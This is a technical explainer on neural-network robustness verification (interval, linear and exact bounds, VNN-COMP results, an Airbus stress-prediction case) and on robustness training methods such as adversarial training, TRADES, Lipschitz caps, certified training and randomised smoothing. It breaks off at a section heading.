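VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, includes a set of problems called SoundnessBench, whose designers hid failing inputs from projected gradient descent, a standard attack. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overall winner found failing inputs for 45 of the 60 SoundnessBench problems, while SuperSimple, a baseline program that searches only with projected gradient descent, found none. The results show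 that a network can have failing inputs even when a standard attack finds none, but because the problems are artificial, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary networks.

### Bounding the output layer by layer

Interval propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Here h₁ lies between 1 + 0 = 1 and 3 + 2 = 5, and h₂ lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. Replacing negative values with zero puts z₁ between 1 and 5 and z₂ between 0 and 3. The range for y is then from 1 − 3 = −2 to 5 − 0 = 5.

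If τ is 4, y is allowed to range from −2 to 6, and this calculation proves that the requirement holds for all the infinitely many permitted inputs. If τ is 3, y must stay above −1, and the calculation neither proves nor disproves the requirement.

The true range of y is 0 to 4. The interval is too wide because the calculation does not account for both neurons having the same inputs. A y of −2 requires z₁ to be 1, which happens only when x₁ is 1, and z₂ to be 3, which happens only when x₁ is 3. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

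Linear bounds keep track of part of this dependence. Instead of two numbers, they enclose each neuron between two straight-line functions of the inputs. The first neuron is positive throughout the region, so z₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron switches on within the region. Its output is never less than h₂, and it never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of its range, which is 0.75(h₂ + 1). Substituting these gives

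y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.75

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

Over the permitted inputs, the first expression is never below −0.5 and the second is never above 4. The resulting range is 4.5 wide, while the interval method gives a range 7 wide and the true range is 4 wide. These bounds prove the requirement when τ is 3 but not when τ is 2.2.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, works backwards from the output. According to Ducoffe, this gives tighter bounds than working forwards, but it needs bounds on the inner neurons first and takes at least as much computation as computing a gradient. Working forwards takes about as much computation as running the network once.

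### Solving exactly

All the remaining slack comes from the second neuron, which is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. An exact method treats the two cases separately. If the neuron is on, y equals 2x₂ and ranges from 0 to 4. If it is off, x₁ is no larger than x₂, so both inputs lie between 1 and 2, and y equals x₁ + x₂ and ranges from 2 to 4. Combining the two cases gives the true range of y, which is 0 to 4.

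Mixed-integer programming hands this choice to an optimisation program. The engineer adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1 and writes the second neuron as four inequalities:

z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ h₂, z₂ ≤ 3δ, z₂ ≤ h₂ + (1 − δ)

When δ is 1, the inequalities force z₂ to equal h₂, and when δ is 0, they force it to be zero. The program then minimizes and maximizes y. The 3 in the third inequality and the implied −(−1) in the fourth come from the interval bounds on h₂, so tight bounds also help exact solving. The first neuron needs no switch because the bounds already show that it is always on. Satisfiability solvers handle the same cases differently, by checking whether any input satisfies both the network's equations and the negation of the requirement.

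| Tolerance τ | Gradient attack | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Exact solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Finds nothing | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 3 | Finds nothing | Undecided | Proved | Proved |
| 2.2 | Finds nothing | Undecided | Undecided | Proved |
| 1.5 | Finds a violation | Undecided | Undecided | Violated |

One switching neuron gives two cases, and k switching neurons give up to 2ᵏ. For a network with 330 hidden neurons, that could be about 10⁹⁹ cases. In practice, solvers avoid checking most of them through *branch and bound*. They split on one neuron or input, compute fast bounds for each half, discard any half in which the bounds already prove the requirement, and split the rest again. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, will always reach an answer for networks of this type "given enough time", according to its entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues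 (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The time needed depends heavily on the network.

### The Airbus stress network

Airbus applied all three checks to research networks that predict stress in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it. Maintenance is often planned as if every aircraft in a fleet had seen similar and rather heavy use. Fast predictions of the stresses each aircraft has actually sustained could let an airline service each one according to its own history.

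Each network takes 216 loads, passes them through two hidden layers of 165 neurons, and outputs 81 stresses. It has about 77,000 adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Ducoffe and colleagues trained five versions for between 2 and 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They describe these versions as less mature than the models Airbus intends to use.

The stability property lets each load vary independently by up to 5% of its value. With fᵢ for the i-th predicted stress, x for the original loads and x′ for the altered ones, every one of the 81 outputs must satisfy

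|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1, if |fᵢ(x)| is at most 10

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 × |fᵢ(x)|, otherwise

in normalised units. Airbus calls this the bow tie, after the shape of the permitted band. The fixed tolerance in the middle is necessary because 5% of a stress near zero would be almost nothing.

The engineers checked 1,000 test points drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They first attacked every point, trying to push each output up and then down, because a single violation is enough to show that a point is not robust. They then applied CROWN to the points where the attacks had found no violation, and sent those that CROWN could not decide to a mixed-integer solver.

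| | Trained for 2 epochs | Trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack found a violation | 442 | 448 |
| Linear bounds proved stability | 554 | 529 |
| Exact solver proved stability | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time with the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

About 45% of the points were therefore not locally stable. For these networks, the exact solver found no violations that the projected gradient descent attack had missed, but Ducoffe and colleagues warn that more stable models may require stronger attacks. For the 500-epoch version, the solver took 307 seconds to check its 23 points, or about 13 seconds each, while CROWN had dealt with 552 points in 1.9 seconds. The total time would have risen from 320 to 580 seconds without the bounds, and to 827 seconds without the attack.

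The 45% figure is partly due to how strict the property is, since one bad output out of 81 is enough to fail a point. If each output failed independently on only 0.74% of points, about 45% of points would still fail. The actual failures are uneven. Ducoffe reports that most outputs are naturally robust and that about 40% cause problems.

The tolerance for changes in the output also drops abruptly, from 1 at a predicted stress of 10 to about 0.5 just above it, and doesn't return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found most violations above 10 and almost none below.

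Even an exact physics calculation could fail this test, because some loads partly cancel each other. Lift bends a wing upwards, for example, while the weight of its fuel and engines bends it downwards. Two such loads might contribute +60 and −40 to a stress of 20. If the first rises by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the true stress rises by 3 + 2 = 5, but the property permits a change of only 1. An exact calculation would also fail a stability test if the tolerance were tighter than the true slope. The published counts don't separate such cases from real defects in the network. Ducoffe and colleagues call the requirement very permissive at one point, yet they conclude that looser limits deserve investigation. That seems right, and the first step would be to check how often the original simulation passes.

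The property compares the network only with itself, so the stable 55% measures stability, not robust accuracy. Ducoffe and colleagues give no prediction errors for the five versions, so their results can't show how much accuracy would be lost by making the network stable. Longer training didn't make the network more stable, as 44.2% of points failed after 2 epochs and 44.8% after 500. They recommend making stability part of the training objective, which Airbus has since tried.

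### The price of proof

Longer training did make the network harder to verify. The two versions have the same architecture and almost the same number of stable points, but the 500-epoch version left nearly six times as many points for the exact solver, and the whole verification took 19 times as long. This creates a second trade-off, because a designer may have to give up accuracy to get a network that can be proved robust, even if the more accurate network is just as robust.

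The simplest way to make verification easier is to use fewer neurons, but a smaller network can represent fewer functions. A network of this type computes a function made of flat pieces, and with one input and one hidden layer, the number of pieces is at most one more than the number of neurons. Approximating the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 with n equal pieces leaves an error of at least 1/(8n²), so halving the number of pieces makes the smallest possible error four times as large. A small network may lose almost no accuracy if the true stress is nearly a linear function of the loads, but the loss could be serious if that function bends sharply, for instance where a panel begins to buckle.

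Measurements on image classifiers show both sides of the trade-off. Kaulen trained pairs of networks that differ in width, using a method that minimises a computed bound on the worst-case error, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Ladner and colleagues give the results, with ε as a fraction of the pixel range:

| Images and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved robust accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
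|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the first pair, the wide network is almost two points more accurate, but its proved robust accuracy is nearly six points lower. It could be the more robust of the two, though, because some or all of the undecided images may be robust. The standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. A designer who has to rely on proofs would still choose the standard network, because undecided images don't count as evidence of robustness.

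The penalty did not appear on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The wider network did slightly better there on both measures, although α,β-CROWN left more images undecided for it than for the narrower network.

A network's size is also only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of neurons that switch on or off within the permitted region matters more, and this depends on the weights and ε as well as the total number of neurons. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons switch while its outputs stay the same. The rewritten network is exactly as accurate and robust as the original, but harder to verify. Conversely, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of those problems alter only one pixel.

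### What verifiers could settle in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The tools competed on 16 regular sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN came first. It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools on 24 regular sets. Each problem combines a network, a requirement and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The best result of any tool varied widely between sets:

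| Problem set | Number of varying inputs | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 100% of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins Aerospace) | 400–800 | 100% of 62 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 89% of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 80% of 200 |
| Hard problems from the width comparison above | 3,072 or more | 63% of 60 |

Exact verification is now routine for networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, which have 300 neurons. The first attempts at these verification problems took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within a limit of about two minutes. Splitting was essential, because SuperSimple, which tries an attack and then linear bounds but never splits, solved only half of them.

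The low percentages for images exaggerate how hard it is to prove robustness. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, left out the images that CROWN could prove robust by itself. Kaulen made the last set hard on purpose, taking 18 of its 60 problems from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN failed on only 5% of all 60,000 images in the width comparison. But these images are tiny compared with those from an aircraft camera, and the perturbations amount to a few brightness steps per pixel. Four tools settled all six problems on a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, but always by finding a counterexample, so the result is no evidence that anyone can prove robustness at that size.

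A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample for a claimed violation. Most of the 1,135 such cases came from one unfinished entry with a late bug. α,β-CROWN had one case and Vibecheck had none. Vibecheck came second, and its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. On a set of image transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the next best tool. This result is hard to check because the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed this set, had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

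Running several verifiers offers some protection against such errors and may settle more problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading tools tended to complement each other, and that two tools in the 2022 competition each solved many problems the other missed. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

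Many verifiers also model the network with exact real numbers, whereas the computer running it rounds at every step. If an output is close to a limit, rounding can move it to the other side. A proof about the trained network may therefore not hold for the installed version, especially if engineers have converted it to fixed-point numbers.

### Between the proved points

Even a correct proof for every test point covers only a small box around each one. A new set of loads falls inside one of Airbus's boxes only if all 216 loads are within 5% of their values at a single test point. If each load independently had a 90% chance of being that close, the chance for all 216 would be about one in eight billion. Real loads rise and fall together, so the true chance is higher, but most flights probably involve loads that no box contains.

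For those flights, the test results provide statistical estimates but not proof. If the 1,000 points are a fair random sample of operation, about 55% of points in service are stable, plus or minus 3 percentage points. If all 1,000 had been stable, the engineers could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of points in service were unstable. That bound is useful for a maintenance tool but far too weak for a function whose failure could cause a crash. It also holds only while the aircraft flies in conditions like those sampled.

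With few inputs, engineers can cover the whole domain instead. The ACAS Xu requirements apply to ranges of encounters, and a verifier can divide those ranges into boxes until it has settled every box. Cutting each of five inputs into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes, but cutting 216 inputs the same way gives 10²¹⁶. Another set of problems in the 2026 competition contains safety requirements for control systems that must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. These problems have two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12, half of them by finding violations. Requirements of this kind must make sense without a label for each input, such as "never turn towards the other aircraft". The bow tie can also be extended to a whole domain by comparing every pair of nearby inputs, but the calculation is much harder with 216 loads.

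One workaround for networks that use cameras is to reduce the number of inputs. One of the 2026 problem sets has a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one violation. Each proof covers every image the generator produces within a range of positions and headings, rather than only images close to a single photograph. The proofs don't apply to scenes the generator never produces, which may include a wet taxiway reflecting the sun.

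## Training methods that exchange accuracy for robustness

A verifier can find a network's unstable points, but removing them requires changing the network. Engineers can change the quantity that training minimises, restrict the functions that the network can represent, or combine many runs of the network into one answer. Each method has at least one setting that trades clean accuracy against robustness. Most of the methods produce a network of the usual form that takes no longer to run on the aircraft, but randomised smoothing needs a hundred runs or more for every answer.

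### Random perturbations in the training data

*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of the training examples, with labels that still apply to them. With L for the cost function, or loss, and n for a random perturbation, training minimises the average of

L(f(x + n), y)

The engineer sets the size of n and the share of altered copies. If the model is linear, L is the squared error, and each input receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the average over the noise equals

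(f(x) − y)² + s² × (sum of the squared weights)

The noise therefore acts as a penalty on large weights. Take again the hypothetical stress that rises by 80 MPa per g, and suppose that load factor varies in service with a standard deviation of 0.3 g. The slope that minimises the penalised loss is

80 × 0.3² / (0.3² + s²)

In this example, training with noise of 0.05 g, about the size of the sensor's own errors, reduces accuracy very little. The model's slope is 77.8 MPa per g, and its typical error on clean inputs is 0.65 MPa. Training with noise of 0.3 g roughly halves the slope to 40 MPa per g, so a sensor error of 0.05 g moves the prediction by 2 MPa instead of 4, but the typical error on clean inputs rises to 12 MPa.

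Training with random noise is a weak defence against worst-case input errors. If a prediction depends equally on 216 loads, independent errors of equal size in those loads typically move it about 15 (√216) times as far as a single error would. The worst combination of signs moves it 216 times as far, but random sampling will almost never produce that combination.

When no attacker chooses the perturbations, the right target may be a model's average error over them rather than its worst-case error, which most robustness research bounds. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis carried out jointly with Airbus, Vidot (2022) derived upper bounds on this average error for classifiers that take a majority vote among many simpler ones.

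Data augmentation does not change the installed network's structure or running time. However, it may help only against the disturbances that the engineers simulated, and training against noise can even reduce robustness to fog.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Where augmentation uses random perturbations, adversarial training uses the most damaging ones and minimises the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

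*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual adversarial training method for CIFAR-10. Each pixel value may change by up to 8/255, and the search for a change that misleads the model takes ten gradient steps of 2/255 each. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the permitted range, and the other six allow the search to correct a wrong initial direction. With the search, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

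The main setting is ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with ten-step training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at ε = 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Always choosing the same one of the ten classes would score 10%.

Training with fewer search steps takes less compute but can fail suddenly. In the same work's results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a one-step method called N-FGSM scored 22.68% at 8/255, close to the 23.78% from ten-step training. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0%, while ten-step training reached 4.13%.

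Zhang and colleagues designed a method called TRADES to give the engineer direct control over the exchange. It starts from an identity. A robust error occurs either because the model is already wrong on the undisturbed input, or because it is right there but a permitted perturbation changes its answer. The second kind is the *boundary error*, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the two hypothetical runway networks in the first section, the sums are 8% + 14% = 22% for network A and 14% + 2% = 16% for network B. TRADES gives each part its own term and minimises the average of

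L(f(x), y) + β × max D(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where D measures how far apart the class probabilities at x and x′ are. The weight β sets the balance. If the two terms simply counted errors and unstable images, network A would score 8 + 16β and network B 14 + 3β, and training would prefer B once β exceeded 0.46. The real terms are smooth quantities that a gradient can reduce, so β isn't a literal exchange rate between percentage points, and engineers have to find a good value by trial.

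The second term contains no label, so it rewards the network for keeping its answer whether or not that answer is right. Only the first term trains the network to answer correctly. With a very large β, a constant output would be close to optimal.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other.

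| β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points, or nine images out of 10,000. Beyond 3, both accuracies fell, so raising β further sacrificed clean accuracy without improving robustness. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which β = 5 gave the highest robust accuracy for a different architecture, so the best value doesn't carry over from one network to another.

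Once its weights are frozen, a network trained by either method has the same form as any other and runs at the same speed. Neither method proves anything about the network, so the engineer still has to verify it. A network large enough to score well on images may be too large for exact verification methods.

Other penalties can replace the search. Shi-Garrier added a term that pushes the network to turn equal small steps in the input into equal small changes in its output probabilities. He tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against Euclidean perturbations.

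### Scores on a common benchmark

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* tests such methods with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that their results can be compared. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracies measured by attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. The numbers in a name such as WideResNet-34-10 give the network's depth and width.

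| Year | Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | RobustBench |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | RobustBench |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, no extra data | 85.29% | 57.14% | RobustBench |
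| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% | RobustBench |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | Wu and colleagues |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | *VanillaBench* |
| 2025 | Large vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |

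The TRADES entry used a slightly smaller ε of 0.031, or 7.9/255. Its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower than that of the 2018 network with the same architecture, and its robust accuracy was 9.0 points higher.

Both clean and robust accuracy later improved. The table shows that clean error fell from 13% in 2018 to 4% in 2025, while boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, fell from 43 percentage points to 21. The best network of 2025 still misclassified a quarter of the test images under attack.

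The top of the ranking has hardly changed since 2024. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still ranks the MeanSparse network as the most robust of its 98 models for this test, none of which is newer than 2024. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by adding an operation that blocks the network's most common and least informative internal variations. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the 73.71% network first. The vision transformer is missing from the *VanillaBench* collection, so its score comes from its developers' own test. Differences of half a point mean little, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested on a fixed quarter of the images and obtained scores about half a point higher than the official ones.

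When RobustBench tested published claims of robustness with AutoAttack for its 2020 ranking, four defences with clean accuracy between 89% and 94% had robust accuracy below 2%. If a training method seems to make a model robust without reducing its accuracy, an aircraft designer should first suspect that its developers tested it with too weak an attack.

The measured loss of clean accuracy also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The 2025 transformer is nearly four points less accurate than the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, which reaches 99.50%. It is a point more accurate than the ordinary network in the first row, but that network is old and small.

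*VanillaBench* therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, both at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. The real loss of accuracy could be larger, because the ordinary models' scores come from published training recipes, often old ones, while many of the robust models had extra data. The loss was greater with CIFAR-100's 100 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten, which fits the idea that finer distinctions depend more on features a perturbation can erase.

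A smaller ε reduces the loss of clean accuracy. A second CIFAR-10 test limits the change to an image to a Euclidean length of 0.5, equivalent to about 2.3/255 if every number in the image changes equally. In this test, Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 97.00% clean and 86.06% robust accuracy.

### What extra data and larger networks buy

Extra training data has narrowed the gap most. In 2020 it raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7 points. Since then, researchers have mostly used synthetic images as the extra data. These come from generative models, networks that learn to produce new images resembling their training set.

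Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train their smaller transformer, and tested it with a 40-step gradient attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. Raising the share from zero to 90% increased clean accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40% and robust accuracy from 56.85% to 73.77%. This supports the explanation that much of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 comes from too few examples, at least for this type of network, which needs more data than most. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered just as much. Clean accuracy was 94.35% with one optimiser and 75.06% with another, with no gain in robustness from the second.

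The quality of synthetic images matters more than their number. WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.74% clean and 66.11% robust accuracy when trained with 100 million synthetic images from a 2021 method. With 50 million from a better generator, it reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

Larger models and longer training help less. Wu and colleagues started with a transformer of 85 million weights that had 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% robust accuracy. Using a transformer with 302 million weights instead raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. Training the smaller model three times as long raised them by 0.6 and 1.2 points, and training the larger model for five times the original length raised them by 1.4 and 3.7 points.

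At the stated speeds, and assuming the usual 50,000 images per epoch, the basic run would take under three hours on a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips, and the longest would take about 43 hours. The longest run used the larger network and gained an extra 1.4 and 3.7 points, but it would take about 16 times as long on the same hardware.

A smaller network can be more robust than a larger one trained with the same computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted formulas to the results, and concluded that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data used to train them. A network with 79 million weights then beat one with 267 million by about one percentage point in robust accuracy, with the same training budget and similar clean accuracy.

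Their formulas also predict that a network half the most compute-efficient size needs only about 10% more computing to train. This is a good trade for an aircraft, because training happens once on the ground, while the installed network runs on a small computer for years. A smaller network may also be easier to verify.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Training the record network of 2024 took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching the human level, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors.

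To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the 2,629 attacked images that the team's network had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Some looked so much like a different class that they misled the people too. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three readers from the same team are weak evidence for an exact figure, but the result agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' finding on MNIST that part of the measured failure at the customary ε is caused by the test itself.

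Extra training data is easier to get for a stress predictor than for an image classifier. The original physics calculation gives the correct answer for any set of loads, so producing more examples takes computing time, but their labels are certain to be correct.

### Networks with a capped slope

The remaining methods produce a robustness guarantee along with the network. One of them caps the network's Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of the constants of its layers. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs, so only the weights need to be constrained.

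In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every distance by √2. Subtracting one neuron from the other can stretch distances by up to √2 again, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. If both inputs may be off by up to 1, the input can move a distance of at most √2, and y can change by at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The true maximum is 2, and the two layer-by-layer methods gave bounds of 4 and 2.5. The engineer computes the constant only once, because it holds at every input.

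In a capped network, the training algorithm rescales each layer's weights after every update to keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Suppose the network outputs a score that is positive for "runway" and negative for "no runway". A score of 0.7 can't reach zero unless the input moves by at least 0.7, so the size of the score shows how far the input can safely move, without extra computation.

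Béthune and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that such a cap doesn't in itself make a classifier less accurate. If a network with constant 50 classifies well, dividing its score by 50 gives a network with constant 1 and exactly the same answers. What changes is the outcome of training, and there the loss sets the balance. Let m be the score multiplied by the correct sign, so that it is positive for a right answer. A common loss is

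log(1 + e^(−Tm))

where the engineer chooses T, called the temperature. The pull of an example on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(Tm)). Compare an image that is wrong by 0.1 with one that is right by a comfortable 1. At T = 1, the wrong image pulls only twice as hard, so training may leave it wrong if that widens the margins of other images. At T = 20, it pulls about 400 million times as hard, and training concentrates on correcting errors and ignores margins that are already wide. A high temperature thus favours clean accuracy and a low one favours robustness. In an uncapped network the choice has little lasting effect, because the weights can simply grow until every m is large.

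The argument about dividing the score fails for a stress predictor, because its output has to equal the stress, not just have the same sign. The cap causes errors wherever the true stress changes faster than the cap allows. A designer can avoid these errors by using the physics to find the steepest true slope and setting the cap no lower than that. In deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually larger than the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so limiting the product may make the network flatter than the cap requires and reduce its accuracy.

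The guarantee is also stated in straight-line distance, which suits some disturbances poorly. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, so a guarantee that holds up to a distance of 0.7 does not cover that change.

### Training on computed bounds

*Certified training* puts the bound computation into the loss. For each training example, interval propagation gives a range for every class score under all perturbations up to ε. The algorithm then takes the least favourable combination, with the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible for all the others, and computes the loss there. Call this L_bound. It is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. Training minimises the average of

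κ × L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) × L_bound

With κ = 1 this is ordinary training, and lowering κ gives more weight to provable robustness. Engineers usually start with a small ε and a high κ, then gradually raise ε and lower κ, because an untrained network's intervals are so wide that the bound is of little use for training. Computing the intervals takes about as much work as two passes through the network, so each iteration takes far less computation than one that uses a ten-step attack.

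The loss of accuracy comes from the width of the intervals. In the two-neuron network, the true output stays within 2 of its central value, but the intervals allow a deviation of up to 4. Training would therefore penalise the network for failures that cannot happen. It could shrink the intervals only by reducing the weights or by no longer subtracting two quantities that rise and fall together. That is a serious restriction for a stress predictor, because the stress in a wing is often a small difference between large loads that partly cancel.

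A gentler mixture uses the attack loss L_attack from adversarial training in place of the clean loss:

(1 − α) × L_attack + α × L_bound

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss found by an attack, which may miss the worst perturbation, and the loss given by a bound, which may exaggerate it. Training can combine these two losses, with α as the weight on the bound. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives training on the bound alone. For each example, some value of α would match the true worst-case loss exactly, but nobody knows that value in advance.

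The networks that Kaulen trained to compare widths give a rough idea of how much accuracy certified training loses. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the standard-width network had 57.2% clean accuracy and 35.5% proved robust accuracy, whereas the best adversarially trained networks exceed 93% and 73%. The comparison is unfair to certified training because the adversarially trained networks had enormous amounts of data and their robust accuracy is only an upper bound. Even so, 57.2% is so far below the 94.78% of an ordinary network that certified training at this ε would be hard to justify for a camera.

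Certified training is more attractive when the perturbation bound ε is small or the network has few inputs. The installed network has the usual form but is easier to verify, which engineers seeking certification for a component would value more than most.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how the aircraft would use it. The computer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the network, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer then can't change for any perturbation with a straight-line length below

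R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With only two possible answers, this simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Moving the input by a distance R shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by R/σ standard deviations. In the least favourable case, the boundary between the answers is a flat surface directly in its path. The probability p_A then falls to one half exactly when the shift reaches Φ⁻¹(p_A).

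The noise level σ affects the balance between accuracy and robustness. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99%, the radius is 0.58. Doubling σ would double the radius if p_A stayed the same, but the network now has to recognise much noisier images. If p_A drops below 88%, the radius falls below 0.58. Engineers therefore also train the network on noisy images, which reduces its accuracy on clean images, as any heavy augmentation does.

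No one can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the computer estimates it from the votes. Suppose that every vote agrees, σ is 0.25, and the engineers want 99.9% confidence. The radius they can claim is then

| Runs of the network | Radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

If a camera delivers 20 images a second, the model would have to run 2,000 times a second for the first row of the table and two million times a second for the last. An onboard computer might manage a hundred runs per image if the model is small, but probably not the numbers in the other rows. One compromise is to compute radii for test images on the ground and use fewer votes in flight, though a decision from few votes may differ from the majority decision to which the radius applies.

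Smoothing can also give different answers to the same image because it draws fresh noise each time, which makes faults in avionics hard to reproduce. Fixing the noise in advance removes this variation, but the statistical argument holds only if the noise is independent of the input. Smoothing does work for a network of any size or internal design, because it uses only the network's answers. It makes less sense for a stress predictor, where averaging over noisy loads would round off sharp bends in the predicted curve, such as the one at the onset of buckling.

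### Airbus retrains its stress network

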